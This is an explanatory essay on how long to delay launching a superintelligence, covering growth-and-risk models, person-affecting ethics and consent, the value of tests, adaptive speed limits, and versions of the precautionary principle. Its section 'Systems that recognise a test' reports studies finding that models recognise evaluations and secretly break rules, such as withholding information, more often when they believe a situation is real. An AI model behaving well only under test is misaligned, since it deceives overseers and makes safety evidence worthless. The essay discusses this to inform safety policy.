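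If technology never makes the world safe, extinction is certain however fast technology advances, and speeding it up for a while makes no difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that the danger will pass. As in Jones's models, people are willing to give up more for safety as they become richer. Risk may rise at first, while people are poor enough to accept dangerous technologies, and fall later as richer people pay to control them.

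This result assumes that everything speeds up at once, including safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can fail if dangerous technology speeds up and protection does not. In one example, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time as protective measures improve. If technology grows slowly enough, total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If technology grows faster while protection improves only at its old pace, the risks add up without limit and survival becomes impossible.

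The result also concerns state risk, whereas launching a superintelligence is largely a step risk. If each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of causing extinction, doing the same experiments sooner does not change the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can raise or lower this kind of risk, and that never doing the most dangerous experiments could lower it.

In the example with a 0.1 per cent yearly extinction risk and r at 0.1, the stopping rule gives a best wait of 39 years, and humanity has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. If safety work became twice as fast, the best wait would fall to 23 years and the chance of survival would rise to 97 per cent. Launching after 23 years without faster safety work would lower that chance to 93 per cent. The argument for faster technology is therefore a good reason to speed up safety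 research, but it does not by itself justify an earlier launch.

### Is the future really that long?

The argument for a long delay also assumes that humanity will be safe afterwards. Several philosophers have suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", a brief period in which it can destroy itself but does not yet know how to protect itself. Thorstad, a critic of this idea, emphasises that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this.

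His doubt greatly changes the value of preventing extinction. If a hazard of 1 per cent a year continued forever, humanity could expect to last only another 100 years. Lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point would then add one year to humanity's expected future, rather than the ten million it would add if humanity could expect to last a billion years. To expect a billion years, people have to believe that the average hazard after the launch will be about one in a billion a year. If the danger never passes, reducing any one risk is less valuable, because preventing one disaster often only means that another kills everyone soon afterwards.

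A superintelligence that did what people intended might end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggests that it could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If so, a safe launch is worth far more than one year of survival. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their new model answers his criticism. It gives a reason why a rich society might reduce its risks, but they assume that policymakers respond sensibly to the danger, which a theoretical model can't establish.

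The objection is weaker against a delay of decades than against one of millions of years. Binder's calculation requires only that the future after a successful launch be much longer and safer than the wait, not that it last a billion years. But if a successful launch would leave humanity in as much danger as before, people would have no reason to launch for the sake of survival.

### Who counts, and who decides

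The choice between views can be a choice between real losses. Suppose people now alive die at 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and r is again 0.1. A launch after 17 years is best for living people, and one after 39 years is best for humanity's survival:

| Launch after | Chance that a person now alive survives the wait and the launch | Chance that humanity does |
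|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 77% | 89% |
| 39 years | 67% | 95% |

The longer wait lowers living people's chances by 10 percentage points and raises humanity's by 6. On a view that counts all future lives equally, that 6-point gain is worth almost any sacrifice, but on a strictly person-affecting view it matters only as far as it benefits people who already exist.

There is a serious argument for this view, though it can sound callous. As Thornley explains, not creating a person who would have had a good life makes no existing person worse off. Counting every possible life can also require people to sacrifice a great deal for a slightly better chance that strangers will exist in a million years. Many people find that hard to accept, even if they also think extinction would be terrible for reasons other than the deaths.

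Even a modest concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. If living people would give up a tenth of their own chance of a long life to protect those who come after them, they could wait about 36 years instead of 17, which is nearly as long as humanity's survival requires. The short delays in Bostrom's paper therefore depend on giving future people no weight at all.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving future people out. He finds it striking that a philosopher known for defending the interests of distant generations would set them aside in a paper about extinction. He also objects that the paper measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. Many people alive today want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue after they die.

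Bostrom told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a better moral theory, so its implications are worth working out. At the top of his paper's online version, he warns that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors, and he writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also told critics that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. His opponents replied that governments do plan for storing nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

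Haggstrom calls the disclaimer a form of deniability, since Bostrom chose which question to study first and readers may take the answer as advice. They have some reason to, because Bostrom ends the paper by suggesting that developers move quickly towards the technology and then be prepared to slow down before releasing it. But it is unfair to treat the calculation as a hidden recommendation when Bostrom states in the paper's title that it is about existing people. A policymaker can use it to estimate what people now alive would lose from a delay, as long as someone also estimates what everyone else would lose from a hasty launch.

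The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient decides only whether to have her own operation, while a developer who launches a superintelligence decides for 8 billion people. Haggstrom argues that such a developer should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he expects, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

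Consent matters even if Bostrom's calculation is right. A doctor may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise her life expectancy. But a majority vote on how long to delay would not be fair either. Someone who will die within a year could lose her only chance of a cure because healthy voters prefer to wait, and people who have not been born cannot vote.

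## When is it worth waiting to learn more, and at what stage?

The stopping rule assumes that developers know the starting risk and how fast it falls, so they could use it to set a launch date years in advance. Real developers know neither, but they learn more when they test a system, watch people use weaker ones, or let time pass, and what they learn may change their minds about launching. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody makes the system safer in the meantime.

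### What a test is worth

Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Launching a sound system is worth 1, not launching is worth 0, and launching a flawed system is worth −L. With no further information, a launch is worth 0.9 − 0.1L on average, so the developer should go ahead if L is below 9.

The developer could first run a test that catches 80 per cent of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the system fails, the developer holds it back. If it passes, the chance of a flaw drops from 10 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. Launching only after a pass is worth 0.9 − 0.02L, where 0.02 is the chance that the system has a flaw and the test misses it. The value of the test is the difference between the best result with it and the best result without it:

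| L | Best result without the test | Best result with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 (launch) | 0.898 (launch after a pass) | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.4 (launch) | 0.8 (launch after a pass) | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0 (launch or not) | 0.72 (launch after a pass) | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0 (do not launch) | 0.5 (launch after a pass) | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 (do not launch) | 0 (do not launch) | 0 |

If each month of waiting means a loss of 0.01, the test result is worth a wait of up to 40 months when L is 5, but only about 24 days when L is 0.1. When L is 50, the developer would hold the system back even after a pass because too much risk would remain, so the test is not worth any delay.

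As the stakes rise, a test at first becomes more valuable because the flaws it catches would do more damage. As they rise further, the test also has to be better, because any flaw it misses could be too costly. Launching after a pass makes sense only if the test misses a smaller share of flaws than 9/L, which means catching more than 82 per cent of them when L = 50 and more than 99.1 per cent when L = 1,000.

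Weak tests can be useful together. Suppose that, with L at 50, the developer adds a second test that catches 80 per cent of the flaws the first one missed. Neither test is worth anything alone, but together they catch 96 per cent of flaws and are worth 0.7. The second test has to look for flaws in a different way, because repeating the first would miss the same flaws again, as happened with CrowdStrike's repeated successes.

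False alarms matter most when the stakes are low. If the single test also rejected a tenth of sound systems, its value at L = 5 would fall from 0.4 to 0.31. At L = 0.1 it would be worth nothing, because the developer would do better to launch even if the system failed the test.

### Keeping the choice open

Some information becomes available only with time. Suppose L is 5 and a year of research would show for certain whether the system is flawed. Launching today is worth 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.9, minus the value lost to the delay, because the developer would launch only a sound system. Waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.5.

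The developer might instead be able to launch today and withdraw a flawed system after a year, when it had done only a tenth of the harm. Launching today would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the loss from delay were less than 0.05. The developer would learn the same thing from the research in both cases, but waiting to learn it is worth ten times as much when nobody can undo the launch.

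The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this argument in 1974 by studying decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A town can put off flooding a valley until next year, but it can't easily reverse the flooding once it's done. The economists showed that someone who simply compares average benefits and costs will build too readily if better information is on its way. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

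The option-value argument for delay assumes that waiting does less permanent harm than acting. A developer who holds back a cure can release it later, but that will be too late for patients who die in the meantime. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay when a mistaken launch could kill everyone than when it would do about as much lasting harm as the delay.

### When learning favours less caution

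Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that people should not always be more careful while they expect to learn more. For example, a family that may face a large repair bill in two years has a reason to save now. If an inspection next year will settle whether the bill is coming, the family can save less today, because it will have time to cut back after bad news.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied the same idea to scientific uncertainty in 2000. In their model, consumption today, such as burning fuel, adds to damage that may appear later, and people can cut back once scientists know more. The prospect of better science justifies more caution today if γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, is below 1, and less caution if γ is above 1, as economists often assume.

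These results apply to choices that people can gradually correct. They give a city some reason to try a new traffic scheme before all the studies are finished, but they are little help with a launch that might leave nobody able to scale it back.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. The economy has many sectors, each of which can use a safe old technology or a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back.

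People learn as time passes without a disaster. In their example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance that it is still coming is down to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology once

gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss,

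where μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance per year that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

The safest sectors should therefore adopt the new technology first, with the others following slowly and then faster. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, every sector should be using the new one after about 40 years. By the rule above, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years. The model assumes that nobody dislikes risk for its own sake, so all of this caution comes from the chance of getting stuck.

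Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology can justify a slower rollout. If the technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead of 2.6, the safest sector should adopt it after about 9 years, but the last sector should wait almost 60. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so the harm grows as fast as the benefits. For the most dangerous sector, the loss from being stuck with the technology equals about 290 years of output at the lower growth rate and 2,000 years at the higher one.

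Those figures depend heavily on the discount rate of 4 per cent, which is barely above the higher growth rate. At 6 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the result reverses. The last sector should then adopt the faster-growing technology after about 24 years and the slower-growing one after about 31. Policymakers should therefore take the surprising result seriously as a possibility, but it is not a reason to slow down every technology that improves quickly.

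The model can also help decide what to delay. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt a technology too early, and companies may adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector according to its possible harm or, where that is impractical, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors while the others go ahead. A hospital could then use AI to schedule appointments years before anyone used it to run a power grid.

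### Learning by building

People in this model learn just as fast if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use. Scientists may be able to test a medical AI on old scans, but they can't find out in a laboratory whether a writing assistant will make a generation of students stop studying.

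His model has two periods. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit in each period, but if it is harmful, it also does 4 units of damage in each. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If people could learn nothing, they should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent.

Now suppose that using the technology for one period reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But there is a 70 per cent chance that the technology proves safe and people get a second period worth 0.9, which adds an expected gain of 0.63. The total is 0.43, so the technology is worth trying. The highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 25 per cent to about 39 per cent.

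If people can't stop afterwards, learning by doing makes optimists more careful and mild pessimists bolder. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, they would have adopted the technology everywhere, but with the prospect of learning they should hold back about 30 per cent of its uses. At 26 per cent, they would have stayed away altogether, but they should now adopt it for nearly half. (Some formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips, so these figures come from solving its model directly.)

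Gans summarises how the prospect of learning changes early adoption:

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

His argument works well for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, because a country can survive them and respond. It does not apply to an existential catastrophe, which would leave nobody to benefit in the second period.

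People can learn about a possible catastrophe from smaller failures with the same cause. Developers learned something about what AI models do during tests from the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody died. But a society that relies on such warnings runs the risk that its first serious failure will be too large to survive.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about AI in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two in *Technology Speed Limits*, which models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and a regulator who doesn't know what the company has learned. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

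The regulator sets the cap by asking what she would do if she ran the company and knew only what she knows now. She might let 1 per cent of users have a new system this year and, if nothing goes wrong, 10 per cent next year. The company may stay below the cap but not exceed it. A fixed one-year pause would set the cap at zero for the whole year, regardless of what anyone learned during it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other tax or rule they consider gives society a better guaranteed result in the worst case. The proof rests on several assumptions:

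- The technology is either good or bad for society, and more of it makes a good one better and a bad one worse.
- Nobody can scale it back down.
- The company always knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm, so it is more willing to take risks.
- The regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap.

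If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen herself. If the company stops earlier, it must have learned something worrying or be waiting for news. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society, anything that makes it hesitate would also worry society. Either way, society does at least as well as if the regulator had been in charge.

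The paper also proves that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because companies that expect a regulator to drop an awkward rule next year will plan for its removal instead of following its intent.

Under this guarantee, a company that has privately established that its system is safe must still wait until the regulator is convinced, because she can't tell it apart from a company that is merely confident. A regulator who understood how the company learns might do better on average. There is also no obvious way to measure scale. Users, computing power and ability are different things, and a cap on users doesn't protect against a dangerous model inside the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

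Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains that a hard cap can be safer than a tax because of what they call "weak optimism". Suppose a technology brings everyone a gain of 1 if it is safe, but costs society 100 and the company 10 if it is harmful. Continuing is in the company's interest if the chance of harm is below about 9 per cent, but in society's interest only if it is below about 1 per cent. A few years without bad news may lower the estimated chance from 8 per cent to 5. The company is right to become more confident, but society would still want it to stop. A cap stops the company even if no bad news ever arrives.

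It is easy to read too much into the absence of disaster. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not done significant harm and had taught people a lot. The break-in at Hugging Face came the next month, which shows how quickly a record without significant harm can end. It does not prove the letter right, because nobody knows what a pause in 2023 would have achieved.

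### Waiting until the real system exists

Bostrom argues that developers who can delay for only a limited time should do so late, after the system first works but before they release it at scale. Before then, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how the final one will work. Once it exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their research.

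He divides safety work into five phases. Progress is moderate before the system exists, very fast for a few weeks or months afterwards, and then fast for about a year while researchers solve the easier problems. It then returns to roughly its original pace for several years, and after that it is very slow indefinitely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

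For example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system first works. Safety work halves it in the first three months, halves it again over the following year, and then removes a tenth of what remains each year. If people die at 1 per cent a year, the developer should launch after about 15 months, when the risk is 5 per cent. Waiting another year would remove only half a percentage point of risk, while the deaths during that year would be equivalent to nearly a whole point. The 15-month pause removes 15 percentage points of risk, whereas 15 months of safety research before the system existed would have removed about 2.5, if that research cut the risk by a tenth each year.

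Bostrom finds that it can even be worth speeding up the early phase to reach the more productive one sooner. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have done more good. If chips and programming methods keep improving during an early pause, AI may also advance more suddenly once the pause ends.

The burst of progress is an assumption, though, since nobody has measured how fast safety research goes once a superintelligence exists. The Space Shuttle's software gives a reason to doubt it, because better early work could have prevented many of the failures found late. If a system's basic design is unsafe, studying the finished system may only show researchers that they have to start again. A developer who hurried through the early phase would then have saved little time.

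The late phase is also dangerous in itself, because researchers have to run the system to learn from it. Each experiment gives a badly designed system another chance to do harm inside the company, so the pause is worth much less if the company can't contain the system.

### Letting the evidence set the date

A developer who fixes the length of the pause in advance launches on the same day however the tests go. Bostrom also models a developer who decides as results come in. When the system first works, its chance of causing a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. The developer considers all seven equally likely, so the average risk is 50 per cent. The developer runs a test each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails the test 30 per cent of the time.

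By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. Either result gives the developer a better idea of whether to keep working on the system, without changing how dangerous the system is.

The best plan is then a rule for what to do after each possible series of test results. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. With a fixed pause, the developer holds back safe systems for too long and releases some dangerous ones too soon. Bostrom finds that testing raises the expected value of the outcome in his scenarios, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

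The improvement is small, partly because he assumes infrequent and rather crude tests. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time, so a pass barely distinguishes them. The tests are better at identifying systems that are obviously terrible. He adds that real tests might be more useful than those in his model because they can show researchers what to fix.

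### The hardest moment to stop

A plan to pause at the end of development can fail because that is when people least want to pause. By then, a company has spent its money, promised the product to customers and built something that seems to work. The evening before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying because cold weather might stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The Shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

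This objection lowers the value of a late pause, but it does not always make an early one better. In the example above, the late pause removes 15 percentage points of risk and the early one removes 2.5. Even if the early pause is certain to happen, planning for the late one is better if the late one has more than about a one in six chance of happening. Someone who thinks a company would almost never hold back a finished superintelligence should prefer to slow down earlier.

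Another risk is that a pause never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who stands by cold water and keeps deciding to get in a little later. Even if nobody procrastinates irrationally, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work. After those decades, other healthy people will be in charge and may make the same choice.

Deciding in advance which results would stop a launch, and which would allow it, helps prevent both failures. People can agree more easily that a failed test should mean another six months of work when no one yet knows who will fail it. But a written rule works only if the person enforcing it has the authority to stop a launch. Google's error budgets work because its reliability engineers can block a release, whereas the engineers who warned about *Challenger* could only advise.

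### What a clean record can prove

Even people who are willing to stop need tests that could give them a reason to. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so the strongest claim that n trials without a failure can support, at 95 per cent confidence, is that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

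A system that passes 300 trials may still fail once in every hundred uses. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. An AI company can run that many short conversations, but at that failure rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail about a thousand times daily.

The problem is much worse for the most critical aircraft systems, which must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same rule, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing can't establish this level of reliability for software in any practical amount of time.

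They also considered having several teams write separate versions of a program, so that one version could make up for mistakes in another. This would achieve extreme reliability if the versions failed independently, but different programmers often make the same mistake. Proving that the versions fail independently enough would take as much testing as proving that a single program is reliable. Engineers who need this much confidence have to get part of it from other sources, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof.

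By the same arithmetic, when L is 1,000, a test has to catch more than 99.1 per cent of flaws before a pass can justify a launch. To support the claim that a test is this reliable, researchers would have to plant about 333 flaws in systems, and the test would have to find every one. Even then, they would have shown only that the test finds the kind of flaw researchers think of planting.

### Systems that recognise a test

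The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test as in use. A program that adds up invoices does, but an AI model may not. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each was a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

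Another 2025 paper, by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models secretly broke rules, for example by withholding relevant information. The models did this less when they believed they were being tested and more when they believed the situation was real. The experiments do not show that these models planned to deceive anyone, but a good test result is still weaker evidence if the model knew it was a test.

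If a model recognises every test, running more tests shows only how it behaves during tests. Researchers can make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognises them. Both take time, but they may be a better use of it than running more tests of the old kind.

A test that developers trust too much can be worse than no test. Suppose that, in the first example, half of the flawed systems recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test then catches 40 per cent of flaws instead of 80 per cent. With L at 20, a developer without a test would hold the system back and lose nothing, but one who believed the 80 per cent figure would launch after a pass, with an expected value of 0.9 − 0.06 × 20 = −0.3.

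## Does precaution justify more delay than expected value does?

A developer who doesn't know how far to trust a test can't use it to calculate a reliable launch date. The break-even rule uses *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for cases where nobody knows the probabilities, or where the worst outcome is so bad that weighting it by its probability seems inappropriate. Some versions justify no more delay than a careful cost-benefit analysis would, while others could stop a project forever.

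### Who has to prove what

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under the declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the harm such rules are meant to prevent. By the time scientists had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to avoid severe harm.

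The Rio version only stops a developer who finds signs of a dangerous flaw from treating the lack of proof as a reason to launch. The developer may still weigh the losses from a delay against the harm it would prevent. The delay is therefore about as long as expected value would justify, and it ends when tests show that further waiting would do more harm than good. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this version sensible, although he is a well-known critic of stronger ones.

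In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and proposed a stronger version of the precautionary principle. They wanted whoever proposes a risky activity to bear the burden of proof. The length of the delay then depends on the standard of proof. By the 3/n rule, a company that can run 1,000 independent trials a day needs three days without a failure to show that its system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take more than eight years, and a requirement to prove that no harm is possible would delay the system forever.

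### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new vaccine off the market until its maker proves it safe exposes people to the disease. If a developer can't prove that either launching or waiting is safe, the principle forbids both.

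Defenders have responded by narrowing the precautionary principle. The philosopher Hopster writes that scholars seem to agree that only realistic threats call for precaution. This rules out far-fetched fears but doesn't help when launching and waiting both have realistic dangers. Another philosopher, David Resnik, asks only for "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cost-effectiveness among his tests of what is reasonable, so his version is workable largely because it brings costs back into the decision.

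Other defenders of precaution single out one kind of harm for special treatment. Their versions of it can require more delay than expected value does, because they treat harm from launching differently from harm from waiting.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option is worth 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another is worth 15 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up 8 units in good conditions to gain 1 in bad ones. If the chance of bad conditions is 1 per cent, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9, so the choice looks foolish.

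In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Someone who expects a superintelligence to be dangerous may think that the first, third and fourth conditions hold. The second is harder to satisfy. A healthy person with a good life may not care much about living to 1,400, but a dying patient cares about a cure, and waiting guarantees her nothing. The cautious option must also be acceptable in itself, which it isn't if a long wait exposes humanity to a serious risk of nuclear war.

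When all four conditions hold, Gardiner's rule requires people to wait, no matter how large the benefits of launching might be. The delay ends when one of the conditions fails, which could happen if researchers show that the feared outcome is not realistic or develop tests good enough to give a meaningful probability.

A good probability estimate can end extra caution if the reason for that caution was not knowing the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two grounds for focusing on the worst case. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of unknown probabilities, which leads people to decide as if the odds were unfavourable. *Risk avoidance* means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. If a reliable test puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000, someone who was only averse to ambiguity can go back to expected value, but someone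 who avoids risk will still want to wait longer than expected value justifies.

Cautious rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding an iron compound would save it. The compound would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12:

| Action | If iron saves the lake | If the lake recovers anyway | If the lake dies anyway |
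|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Someone using maximin would do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of adding iron (−17). *Minimax regret* compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could turn out 7 units worse than adding iron, while adding iron could turn out at most 5 units worse than doing nothing, so someone using this rule would add it. A developer using minimax regret would count a cure lost to delay as a reason not to wait, while one using maximin would ignore it unless losing the cure was the worst outcome.

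*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single rule does. That may be true, but a developer would still need to know which practice to follow when the practices conflict over a launch.

### Giving catastrophe extra weight

Sunstein's own alternative, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is more flexible. For irreversible harms, he recommends paying to keep the option of preventing them later, which is the option-value argument for delay. For catastrophes, he adds special precautions against the worst case.

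In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three reasons for precautions against catastrophic harm. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of an enormous loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And some dangers have no known probability. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on it, and only the third is a reason to take more precaution than expected value justifies.

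One way to go further is to multiply the harm from a catastrophe by a weight w, so that a delay is justified if

w × Δp × L > C.

This is the same arithmetic as the British disproportion factor. In the earlier example of a launch with a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by about a tenth each year, the best wait for people now alive was 17 years, when the risk would be about 9 per cent. If each percentage point of launch risk counts double, the best wait is about 23 years and the risk at launch is about 5 per cent. If each point counts ten times, the wait is about 39 years and the risk is about 1 per cent.

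Even a weight of ten therefore adds only about 22 years in this example. The same kind of evidence ends the delay as under expected value, but it has to show a lower risk. Someone still has to choose the weight, and a government that chose it after seeing the test results could justify almost any launch date.

### Never risking ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) calls for an absolute rule for *ruin*, a loss that can't be recovered from, as when a gambler loses all his money and has nothing left to bet. It points out that a small chance of ruin becomes a large one if people keep taking it.

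If an action has a 1 per cent chance of ruin and people take it 70 times, their chance of surviving is

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49,

or about 49 per cent. If AI companies launched 70 systems and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would be slightly more likely than not to die out. With a risk of one in 10,000 per launch, the chance of survival would fall to a half after about 6,900 launches.

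Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. But this follows only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough from one exposure to the next. If the first launch has a 1 per cent risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, humanity has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving all of them, however many there are.

The argument about repetition therefore supports a limit on total risk. For humanity to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 70 equally risky launches, each one's risk would have to be below about one in 7,000. A developer who starts at 1 per cent and halves the risk every three months would have to wait about 18 months. Expected value might justify a much shorter wait for one launch, especially if the developer ignored later launches.

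The paper's other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But this makes a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as bad as a 50 per cent chance. If waiting also carries some risk of extinction, both options have infinite expected harm and the argument gives no reason to prefer either, so a developer would still have to compare the probabilities.

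Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system, so it doesn't forbid every risky activity. It doesn't cover crossing the street, for example, because a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't endanger everyone else. They leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis because an accident would be local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. The rule would cover an AI that could copy itself across the internet, but probably not an ordinary office chatbot.

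The rule delays the systems it covers until their safety is scientifically near-certain. A few years without an accident would be weak evidence, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safe. More testing may never be enough, so the developer's best way to end the delay is to redesign the system so that a failure can't spread, and the delay becomes a ban if nobody can do that.

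The precautionary rule is least convincing when a dangerous technology may be the only way to prevent some other harm. Taleb and colleagues compare using genetically modified crops to prevent famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argue that better policies could feed people without the crops. That is a good answer if the alternative works, but Bostrom's heart patient, who needs dangerous surgery, may have no alternative.

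### When the safety argument may be wrong

Near-certainty is hard to reach because the people who calculate a risk can make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, P(X | A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report normally includes only P(X | A).

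Suppose a report concludes that the risk is one in a billion. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too optimistic. A statistical study cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers would still escape retraction. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains an error. If the theory and the calculation each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, and the model has a 99 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is about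 1.2 per cent.

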